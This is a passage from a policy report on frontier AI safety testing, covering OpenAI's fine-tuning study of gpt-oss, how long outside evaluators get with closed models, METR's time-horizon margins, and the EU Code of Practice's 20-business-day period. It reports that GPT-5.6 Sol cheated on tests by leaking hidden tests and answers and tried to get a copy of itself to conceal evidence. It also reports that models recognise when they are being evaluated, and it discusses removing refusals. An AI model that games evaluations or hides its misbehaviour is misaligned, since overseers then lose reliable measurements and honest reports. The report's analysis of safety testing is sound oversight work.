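METR reviewed the method but did not test the model. OpenAI considered only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risks, that would improve the elicitation or add tests, and that it could carry out within 14 business days (about 20 calendar days) using data it could obtain. That is enough time to add a dataset, rerun a test or repeat a fairly short training run, but a recommendation to add thousands of new, realistic environments to the cybersecurity work would hardly have been feasible.

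METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17. METR's table lists eight as implemented, probably because METR considered one of the nine only partly addressed. The three reviewers together made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

Some of the changes were substantive. METR looked especially closely at ProtocolQA because it was the only one of the four biology tests then in use on which o3 had not beaten the experts. An earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. OpenAI also added the training data with deliberate laboratory errors after METR asked for material closer to ProtocolQA. The new TroubleshootingBench tested the same skill as ProtocolQA, using procedures that no model could have seen online.

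OpenAI turned down three recommendations that reviewers had marked as urgent. One was to let the model make several attempts at every test and pick the best. OpenAI said it had already tried this on some tests and expected little from extending it. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High capability because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI thought this would leave a major gap. The third was to measure how much an attacker could achieve by using closed models for most of the work and open ones only for what the closed models refuse. OpenAI argued that closed models already answer nearly all of the harmless stand-in questions in its tests, so the result would reveal little about real attacks.

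METR also asked for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI first answered that it decides through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders know that o3 was below the High threshold and that OpenAI had chosen to treat another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, but they cannot tell how far below the threshold the fine-tuned gpt-oss was. Knowing that margin matters more for open weights than for a closed model. Tse and colleagues argue that developers of open-weight models should set more conservative triggers, because they lose the safeguards that could catch a mistake after release.

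The review's independence also had limits. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions, but it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper because OpenAI regards drafts as confidential.

### Was the training ineffective or too limited?

One possible reading of the cybersecurity result is that a model which has already had extensive RL gains little from more of it, so testers could skip the slow training runs for such models. The researchers lean toward this reading. They write that gpt-oss had already had a lot of training as an agent, and that they were not surprised when training on hacking tasks failed to improve it much. OpenAI's expertise and the failure of several other approaches it tried give this view some weight.

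The other reading is that the effort was too small to be conclusive. The researchers acknowledge that their training sets were small and left out important skills. The sets had many cryptography puzzles, for example, but no previously unknown flaws in real software. The researchers also used simple tools, although other research had found that agents do better when they can delegate parts of a task to other agents.

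264 challenges is very few compared with later work on ordinary programming. Mehta and colleagues used 1,700 tasks to train a model already built for coding, and it gained 14.6 points on command-line problems. Their tasks were closer to the skill they measured, so the same gain might not have been possible in hacking. But the result shows that RL can still improve a model that has already had agentic training.

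The choice of challenges may have weakened the training further, since gpt-oss already did well on the high-school ones and some of the 264 may have been too easy to teach it much. Using Cybench to decide when to stop training does not show that the model had reached its limit, because a score can also level off due to the tasks or settings.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) also casts some doubt on the claim that gpt-oss never refused hacking tasks. Meta used gpt-oss-120b as a comparison and found several "soft refusals", in which the model described a strategy for solving a challenge without carrying it out. Meta thought these might partly explain why gpt-oss solved none of the hard Cybench challenges. Meta used different software and the released model, so the two findings can both be true. Still, OpenAI may have missed some improvement if it counted only open refusals.

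The cybersecurity experiment is weak evidence that RL elicitation is unnecessary, because it shows only that one training effort, with a small set of puzzles and basic tools, did not make this model much better at hacking. The case for releasing the model is stronger because it does not depend on the model having reached the limit of its hacking ability. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was still below o3, which OpenAI considered well below High in cybersecurity, and it could not complete even the easier simulated networks. A gain as large as the one in Mehta and colleagues' study would have put it ahead of o3 on the professional challenges, but it is impossible to say without the thresholds whether that would have brought it close to High.

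The biology result is more useful for planning a test, because much of the improvement came from removing refusals and from the browser, and a tester with only a few days could try both. That would probably reveal a good deal about a model that refuses dangerous biology questions. The same short test would have found almost nothing in OpenAI's cybersecurity tasks, where any hidden capability would have had to come from longer training.

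### Repetitions in 2026

The researchers hoped other developers would use their method as guidance for open-weight releases. The paper later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. No developer seems to have published a full repetition of the method in 2026, including both RL training in dangerous skills and the removal of refusals, although one came fairly close.

Thinking Machines released its open-weight model Inkling on 15 July 2026. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes "refusal-suppressed variants", which it used to estimate what the model could do in cybersecurity and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons once its safeguards were removed. Two weeks later, Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) called this part of the work a fine-tuning study to elicit worst-case capabilities. The model card's description matches the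 first stage of OpenAI's experiment, the removal of refusals, but it does not mention training to improve the dangerous skills themselves.

Thinking Machines also gave four outside organisations access before the release. Of these, FAR.AI tested for dangerous skills in the weapons fields and cybersecurity, and Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. On the day of the launch, Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was holding back the weights of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, until after testing. It had released those too by 31 July.

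Fully repeating this work on Inkling would have been a much larger job. The model has 975 billion weights, about eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b, and at full precision it needs at least eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs just to run. Its size also means fewer people could retrain it on their own machines, although Thinking Machines sells fine-tuning of Inkling as a service.

Meta left fine-tuning out of its tests of Code World Model, an open-weight coding model with 32 billion weights, because it assumed that a malicious user would lack expertise in developing language models. That assumption is hard to defend for a model that any expert can download, retrain and pass on, and OpenAI assumed a much stronger attacker. Meta gave the model ten attempts of up to 15 minutes at each hacking challenge. It solved 10 of 40 challenges on Cybench, compared with 11 for gpt-oss-120b, and Meta concluded that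 the release added no significant risk. In its report, dated May 2026, Meta acknowledges that a more comprehensive test would include malicious fine-tuning and says it intends to add this in future.

The need for such tests has probably grown since gpt-oss. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.2 trailed two leading closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, by just a few months on cybersecurity and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Removing refusals from such a model would reveal little on those tasks, so testers would have to train it in the relevant skills to find out what an attacker could add. Z.AI, whose staff helped write the framework that recommends such tests, does not appear to have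 published one for GLM-5.2.

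## Outside tests of closed models: from three working days to four weeks

OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss, and outside reviewers mostly commented on the method. With closed models, outside evaluators often run their own tests, but they access the model through the developer's servers and must finish before launch. Among the best-documented cases, the shortest testing period was three working days, and the earliest access came four weeks before release. None of the accounts below mentions an outside evaluator fine-tuning the model.

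### Windows and access, model by model

Michael Chen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (2026), collected the publicly available figures with help from an AI model, and he advises readers to check the originals. The table below therefore uses developers' and evaluators' own reports where possible: OpenAI's system cards for GPT-4.5, for o3 and o4-mini, and for GPT-5; Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6; and METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, adds details about access. The entries for o1-preview, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5 rely on passages Chen quotes. "Not stated" means the listed source does not give the information.

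| Model | Evaluator | Testing window | Access | Fine-tuning access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Not stated | Not stated | Chen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | An earlier checkpoint and some of OpenAI's own results | Not stated | OpenAI |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR | Earlier checkpoints and some of OpenAI's own results | Not stated | OpenAI, Chen |
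| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, with access from four weeks before release | The model's written reasoning in some tests, and background information | No | OpenAI, Future of Life Institute, Chen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | A week or less | An early checkpoint | Not stated | Future of Life Institute, Chen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Two checkpoints, with written reasoning | Not stated | METR |
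| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | Not stated | Not stated | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | An early checkpoint | Not stated | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Not stated; first access 12 days before launch | Two checkpoints | Not stated | Anthropic, Chen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints | Not stated | Chen |
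| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | The final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, and written reasoning | Not on METR's list of what it received | METR |

GPT-5 is the only model here for which a source makes clear whether outside evaluators could fine-tune it. According to the Future of Life Institute, the deepest access any of them received was to a helpful-only or base version, which they could prompt but not fine-tune. METR's list for GPT-5.6 Sol even includes a setup guide for OpenAI's coding harness, so METR would probably have mentioned fine-tuning if OpenAI had allowed it. For the other models, the lack of any mention is weaker evidence that fine-tuning wasn't allowed.

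Testers can learn much more with a helpful-only version, even in a short window. SecureBio's tests of GPT-5, which OpenAI summarises, included biology tasks for agents and long written problems. The standard model refused every prompt in both groups, so its results showed only that the refusals worked. The helpful-only version scored 0.975 out of 1 on one of the agent tasks, and overall it did about as well as the helpful-only version of o3.

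In most of these cases, testers would have had too little time even with permission to fine-tune. METR had 22 days between its first access to GPT-5 and the date it shared preliminary results. In the earlier worked example, testers with prepared environments need about 14 days if the first training run succeeds and 23 if it fails, so METR could have managed one run but not a second. Testers with seven or eight days could have fit in a one-day run at most, and three working days would be too few even for that.

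Some evaluators have had longer. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google gave an outside evaluator more than three and up to five weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that xAI gave one more than five weeks with Grok 4. Neither company named its evaluators, so it is hard to find out what they did with the time. In both cases, evaluators could again question the model but not retrain it. More time therefore does not make RL elicitation possible unless the developer also provides a way to train the model.

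### What happened in METR's two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR published a timeline of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model built for programming. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and a second one on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI confirmed that the second checkpoint was the final model. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR collected all its published results after this warning, apart from some work on the early checkpoint. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

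METR could start again so late because its tasks were ready and it could run many attempts at the same time. A training run would have been much harder to salvage. One begun on 7 November would have been five days in when the warning came. METR does not describe the bug, but if it affected the weights, the trained copy would have had it too.

METR did try several elicitation methods that need no training. It gave the model up to 32 million tokens for each attempt, though tokens beyond the first 5 million helped only modestly. It also tried OpenAI's own coding harness, which appeared to do worse than METR's. When it removed seven tasks it considered faulty, the model's score rose by about 28 percent, and so did GPT-5's. None of this changed METR's conclusions about risk.

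METR relied on written assurances for what it could not test. OpenAI stated that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this. Even if the statement was accurate, it covered only known techniques, so it could not rule out a gain from a training experiment that nobody had run.

### Complaints about time

In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with new models than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They also complained that larger tests were using ever more computing power. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request to build a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark using serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean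 governments. Small organisations may not be able to afford such tasks, however early they start preparing.

The complaint dates back to at least April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, after allowing several months in the past. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automated tests. It also said that there was no agreed recipe for approaches such as fine-tuning, but that it was confident in its methods and described them openly in its reports.

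OpenAI's answer about efficiency is reasonable for tests made of fixed questions but less convincing for RL elicitation, where automation cannot shorten the sequence of training steps. Adding testers doesn't shorten it either. OpenAI reports that more than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours on GPT-5, roughly 12 hours each. That many people can search for ways around a model's safeguards in parallel, but they cannot split up a week-long training run.

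The published testing times have both risen and fallen. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models went from about a week to 8 days and then to 3 working days. Chen warns that many developers never disclose how long their outside testers had, so the known cases may not be typical. The testers who spoke to Axios may well have had less time than before, but nobody has published enough data to tell whether this is true across the industry.

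Even METR's early testing windows limited its conclusions. METR found that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini did not outperform the best public model it had tested. But it could not confidently set an upper bound on their capabilities, because small changes to its harness had improved the results considerably and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. With GPT-4.5, METR ran what OpenAI calls "quick experiments". The results agreed with OpenAI's own figures, which made them more credible, but METR used a harness optimised for o1, which may have lowered GPT-4.5's performance.

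### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Apollo Research had received early checkpoints on 24 and 26 January. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no blatant cases of the model acting against its developer's or users' intentions. However, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it seemed to be in a test. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, so Apollo could learn little from its good behaviour.

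Apollo decided that it could not learn much more without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. In a summary it co-wrote for Anthropic's system card, Apollo asked readers not to treat its testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment (whether the model pursues the goals its developers intend). It is unclear from the summary whether Apollo asked for more time or Anthropic offered any.

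The UK AI Security Institute did report findings on the same model after three working days. It gave the model opportunities to sabotage AI safety research and saw no sabotage. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3 percent of interactions, compared with about 11 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. But when shown two conversations and asked which was the test, it chose correctly 80 percent of the time, compared with 62 and 72 percent for the two older models. The institute cautioned that this awareness might have affected the sabotage results.

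The institute had tested both older models, so it could presumably reuse much of its earlier work. Apollo needed experiments that did not yet exist. Charnock and colleagues similarly observe that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods. RL elicitation would not have solved Apollo's problem, which concerned how the model tends to behave rather than what it can do. But an evaluator who needs to build new training environments would face the same choice between a rushed assessment and none.

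Besides relying on Apollo, Anthropic had tested several checkpoints during training, including helpful-only ones, and used the highest score from any of them in its assessment of dangerous capabilities. It also repeated some behavioral tests while suppressing the model's internal signs that it recognised a test, which requires access to the model's internals. These tests make the release easier to defend, although the company that wanted to release the model ran all of them.

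Anthropic's own evaluators were also short of time. They used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software used to test it, and Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could use this access to influence its results. The company did not think this was a significant risk for Opus 4.6. It also reports that the model performed more than twice as well on one AI research task with an experimental harness as with the standard one. An outside evaluator with three working days would be unlikely to find such an improvement, even though it doesn't require training the model.

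### GPT-5.6 Sol: three results from one test

METR's main measure of an agent is its 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the agent completes half the time. METR gives the agent tasks of many different lengths and fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon does not measure how long an agent can keep running.

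METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

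| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level. Even with those tasks included, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the set's 31 tasks that last eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest. Success rates also fall fairly slowly as tasks get longer. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50 percent horizon, for example, was more than five times its 80 percent horizon. A handful of changed results can therefore move the estimate by many hours.

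Seven months earlier, cheating had much less effect on METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR used another AI model to screen 385 attempts. That model flagged 27, and METR's staff judged 14 of these to be real cheating. Counting those 14 as successes would have raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 3 hours 50 minutes, a factor of 1.4, compared with more than 20 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

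With more time, METR could have closed some of the loopholes and repeated those tasks, but it would still have needed more long tasks with reliable human completion times. RL elicitation on the same tasks could have made matters worse by rewarding any exploits that the scoring program accepted.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This reasoning is sensible, but it makes the conclusion more dependent on OpenAI than a successful measurement would have. As with gpt-oss, OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication.

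METR found the visible misbehavior partly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed similar incidents in its own use of the model and shared them. In some of these, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR might worry more if a future model shows less misbehavior, since the model could have learned to hide it. METR does not think an ordinary test before release could determine whether a model is hiding misbehavior, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

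### A safety margin in place of further elicitation

METR has dealt with limited testing by asking whether a model would still be safe if it were considerably more capable than the tests showed, rather than trying to find the most the model could do. Its GPT-5 evaluation found three risks unlikely "with some margin": that the model could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, that it could seriously mislead them or sabotage their work, and that it could survive and spread outside human control. According to OpenAI's account, METR expected all three to remain unlikely after a further improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5. That improvement raised the time horizon from about 1 hour 30 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes.

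Another reason for METR to look ahead was that the risks it was studying can arise while a company is still using a model internally, or if someone steals the weights. If METR had found a serious problem with GPT-5, the best time to act would have been before it received access.

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR expressed the margin as six months of further progress. The basic calculation is

future horizon = present horizon × 2^(months ahead / doubling time in months)

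For example, METR later estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizons among leading models had doubled about every seven months, but the more recent doubling time was closer to four. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 2.83 in six months, to about 6 hours 27 minutes. With a seven-month doubling time, it would reach only about 4 hours 8 minutes. If a horizon of 6 hours 27 minutes would still be too short for the feared harm, a moderate error in measuring GPT-5 does not matter much.

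METR's actual calculation for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was more cautious. METR assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier, which adds about two months to the projection. Eight months at a four-month doubling time would turn 2 hours 42 minutes into 10 hours 48 minutes. METR also allowed for uncertainty in both the growth rate and the starting point, and took a value near the top of the range, 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Since other reasonable methods gave somewhat different answers, METR used 20 hours as its upper bound.

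METR then had to argue that a 20-hour horizon would not be dangerous. An agent at that level would still fail at least half the time on projects that take an expert longer than 20 hours. METR had tested agents on two such projects, a stargazing program and a text adventure game, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max or its early checkpoint failed all ten attempts. METR added that agents usually do worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks. It concluded that agents on this trend were unlikely to speed up AI research tenfold, or to acquire and defend the resources they would need to operate independently. The argument does not cover sudden breakthroughs, which METR said it could not rule out.

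### When a margin is enough

A safety margin can replace RL elicitation if the margin is larger than the gain the training would have produced. Nobody has published that gain as a change in METR's time horizon, but the coding run by Mehta and colleagues permits a rough estimate. Their model's success rate on command-line problems rose from 67.4 to 82.0 percent, which multiplies the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by about 2.2. On METR's curve, with the slope implied by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's results, the same change in odds makes the time horizon about 2.6 times as long. If the time horizon doubles every four months, this equals about five and a half months of progress.

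The estimate combines two different models and two different sets of tasks, so it gives only the approximate size of the effect. Still, it suggests that training could use up nearly all of a six-month margin meant to cover further progress. GPT-5's horizon would rise from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 6 hours, just under the 6 hours 27 minutes in the example. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon would reach about 7 hours, which leaves room for another six months of progress before METR's 20-hour bound. METR's decision not to train that model was therefore probably harmless for the risks it was assessing.

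The argument is strongest for a closed model that is far from dangerous in a skill the time horizon tracks well. Users cannot retrain such a model, and much of the historical trend already reflects developers' improvements to their training. The argument is weaker if the company later sells fine-tuning for the model or someone steals the weights, because the margin must then also cover what outsiders could add.

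A margin in software tasks is of little use for biology. METR's tasks cover programming, AI research, cybersecurity and general reasoning, so they could not have revealed the large rise in gpt-oss's score on written biology questions after OpenAI removed its refusals. Specialised hacking is harder to judge. METR's tasks include some cybersecurity, but an attacker might train a model on one narrow kind of attack and improve its skill at that attack far more than its average score would suggest. Open weights make any fixed margin less reliable, since attackers can keep training them for years. In each of these cases, testers have to train the model in the skill itself to find out how much it could gain.

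The margin also shrinks as models approach a dangerous level. In its GPT-5 evaluation, METR suggested that more capable models might need "stronger finetuning-based elicitation" and more targeted tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's result by METR's usual method was 11.3 hours, still below the 20-hour bound, but both alternative results were far above it. At the faster rate, even the 11.3-hour figure would grow to about 32 hours in six months. METR's 2025 argument that agents would remain safe covered only agents below 20 hours, so it cannot justify a six-month margin for this model.

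## The EU Code of Practice and its 20 business days

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives "at least 20 business days", or about four weeks, as an appropriate period for most safety tests. The code is a voluntary set of rules for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as GPT-5 and Claude. The figure appears in an appendix to the chapter on safety and security, which applies only to the most advanced models.

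### Whom the period covers and when it starts

Companies that sign the Code must give their "model evaluation teams" enough time to design or adapt tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The time needed depends on the risk, the test method and how new the method is. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of what suits most risks and methods, but sets no strict minimum.

The rule covers a company's own testers, and a separate clause extends it to independent outside evaluators, who must also get adequate access, information and computing power. A company that takes four weeks for its own tests therefore can't give outsiders only three days, unless it can argue that three days were enough for their tests.

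The Code doesn't specify when the period starts. It could start when the evaluators first get working access to the model, or when they begin designing their tests. The wording fits the second reading somewhat better, because design is listed as part of the work. Under that reading, an evaluator who spent two weeks preparing tasks on an older model would have only two weeks left with the new one. The list of work ends with the analysis of results, so the period includes no time for the company to fix a problem that the tests reveal.

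Charnock and colleagues treat the 20 business days as time before release. This reading fits the purpose of the tests, since companies use the results to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable.

### When a company can skip outside tests

A company may go without outside evaluators if it cannot find qualified ones despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risks. If a company started such a call only after finishing the model, the call and the tests together would take about eight weeks.

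A company may also skip outside tests for a model that is at least as safe as an earlier "safe reference model". The earlier model must have gone through the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm, or know of any other difference that would materially increase the risk.

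This exception spares companies a four-week test for every minor update. It is harder to use for a new flagship model, which usually scores higher than the last one. Its weakness is that two models with equal benchmark scores may respond very differently to fine-tuning, and nobody would know without fine-tuning both. A developer would also struggle to justify using it for an open-weight model by comparing that model to a closed one with the same scores, because the Code counts how a company releases a model, and how easily users can remove its safeguards, among the possible sources of risk.

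### Whether the Code expects fine-tuning

Signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. The Code's examples include fine-tuning, better prompts, better tools and more computation per answer. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares companies' practices with this part of the Code, also treats fine-tuning as one of several possible measures. The appendix does not mention RL.

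A more demanding rule requires testers to at least match the elicitation abilities of the misusers in the risk scenario they are examining. If skilled attackers could download a model and retrain it, the testers have to retrain it too. For a closed model without a fine-tuning service, the rule would require retraining only if the scenario includes theft of the weights. The Code's glossary describes one kind of hostile group that has the skills of about ten cybersecurity professionals and can spend several months and up to €1 million on a single operation. Such a group could keep training a stolen model for much longer than 20 business days.

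A company's choice of tests therefore depends largely on which misusers it considers relevant. A signatory could argue, as Meta did for Code World Model, that malicious users would lack the expertise to fine-tune the model. A regulator who disagreed would have to challenge that misuse scenario before challenging the test.

The Code also requires companies to test their safeguards against attacks, and it gives fine-tuning as an example. Fine-tuning a model to attack its safeguards takes much less work than training it in a new skill.

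### Whether an RL run fits

A training run can continue through weekends, so testers can use all 28 calendar days of the period. In the worked example, 28 days is too short for two runs with new environments, but two runs with prepared environments would leave five days to spare. If the company took a week to add training access after opening ordinary access, testers would have time for only one run with prepared environments.

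Tasks that take an agent hours are harder to fit into the 20 business days. Even with prepared environments, a single long run on such tasks takes 26 days in total, so one failure would leave the testers without a result.

The number of runs that fit also depends on when the period starts, which is uncertain. If the testers' first ten days of design work count towards it, they have only 18 days with the model. That is enough for one successful run (14 days in the example) but not for two (23 days). Twenty business days are therefore enough for an RL elicitation run of moderate length, provided that the environments are ready and the period starts when the testers get training access.

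### The evaluators' own standard

In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include SecureBio, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. In a passage that Chen quotes, AEF-1 describes at least 20 business days as "often necessary" for testing "substantially novel systems". The Code gives the same number but describes it as appropriate for most risks and methods, not only for novel systems.

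AEF-1 is more specific about fine-tuning. According to Charnock and colleagues, the forum recommends that evaluators should be able to fine-tune a model whenever its users can, which covers open-weight models and closed models with a fine-tuning service.

Evaluators who adopt AEF-1 can't make a company give them more time, but they can tell the public how much they had. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, discloses its access window and explains how any shortage of resources probably affected its judgment of the risk. It also asks for versions of the model without safety filters or safety training, but its published practices do not include asking to train the model in dangerous skills.

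### Three levels of access

The Code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't explain the term in detail. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to fill the gap. They based the levels on published evaluation reports, research literature, discussions with experts and the Code's own definitions.

| Access level | What evaluators can do | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
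| 1 | Question the model, including checkpoints and helpful-only versions; read its written reasoning; switch safety filters on and off | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2 | Also fine-tune the model on their own data, and see the probabilities it assigns to possible words | At least 20 business days | Models with significant jumps in capability |
| 3 | Also inspect and change the model's internal states, and choose the mathematical objective used in fine-tuning | More than 20 business days | Large jumps in capability when the release decision depends on the tests |

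Charnock and colleagues consider level 2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. As a precedent for level 2's fine-tuning access, they cite an OpenAI service that let customers fine-tune models on their own examples. The service shows that the technology exists, but offering it commercially for released models is different from giving outsiders the same access to an unreleased one. Charnock and colleagues found no case in which an outside evaluator had tried level 3's full access on a closed model.

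RL elicitation falls between levels 2 and 3. At level 2, evaluators can supply training data, but RL also needs a way to adjust the weights according to each attempt's score. The company could run the RL itself, using the evaluators' tasks and scoring program. Otherwise, evaluators could collect the model's successful attempts, fine-tune it on those and repeat the process. This resembles RL, but the model learns nothing directly from its failures. Evaluators whose agreement provides only "fine-tuning access" could therefore be unable to run the test they had planned.

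The proposal is also unclear about how much can be done in 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues consider three weeks too short for designing or repairing tests, citing METR's account of its evaluation of o3. Three weeks are 15 business days, only five fewer than the Code's example. They also say evaluators at level 1 have too little time to rerun tests or design new ones, but they expect evaluators at level 2 to do both, even though each level has the same minimum of 20 business days. Fine-tuning adds work, so evaluators at level 2 would need more time than those at level 1.

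### What the Commission can enforce

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms linked to the models' capabilities. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply, while other companies must show it another way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, Thinking Machines and Z.AI, whose open-weight models appear in earlier sections, are not on the list, so they have made no promise about testing time under the Code.

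The AI Act's duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. For models already on the market when the duties took effect, enforcement begins in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission can now demand information, test a model itself, require a company to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

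The 20 business days are not themselves a legal requirement. A regulator would probably have to show that a short test left the company unable to assess a risk properly, and the company could point to the phrase "for example" in its defense.

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, prefers to begin with discussions. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" a first tool of choice and formal powers an option when dialogue is not enough, and adds that "nothing changes in August" in this respect. The AI Office may have raised testing time in these discussions, but it does not seem to have commented publicly or taken formal action on the subject since August 2026.

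The AI Office's public work on outside testing has dealt with who should do it. In June, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be. The AI Office also chairs a group of signatories that works on applying the Code consistently, and that group would be a suitable place to decide when the 20 business days begin.

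The Commission's tests may eventually be more thorough than those of outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute (2026) describes draft rules from the spring that would let the Commission access a model's weights and use every level of access that the company's employees have. Testers could then fine-tune the model, and they might not have to finish before its launch.

### Whether signatories have kept to the period

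Most published testing periods since the duties took effect have been much shorter than 20 business days. METR had 17 weekdays from first access to preliminary results for GPT-5, and nine for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 over six weekdays, and the UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI and Anthropic, which developed these models, have both signed the Code.

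GPT-5 comes closest to meeting the target. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, the day the Commission published the Code, and OpenAI released the model 20 business days later, on 7 August. But METR shared its preliminary results on 1 August, and Chen notes that it is unclear whether METR still had access until the release. OpenAI could say it met the target if the period runs from first access to launch, but not if it ends when results were due.

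Charnock and colleagues found no leading company that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days. xAI's Grok 4 may be an exception. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that outside evaluators had more than five weeks to test it, but xAI released the model before the AI Act's duties took effect.

These figures don't prove that any company broke its commitment. An evaluator who reuses old tests may need less time, and work done on those tests before getting access to the model might count towards the period. Other outside evaluators may have had longer, and a company's own testers almost certainly had access earlier. A company could claim the exception for models that are no more dangerous than an earlier one, although that would be hard to justify for a flagship model with clearly higher scores. But the Code's period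 includes time to design new tests, which Apollo Research would have needed to assess Claude Opus 4.6.

### Arguments over a fixed minimum

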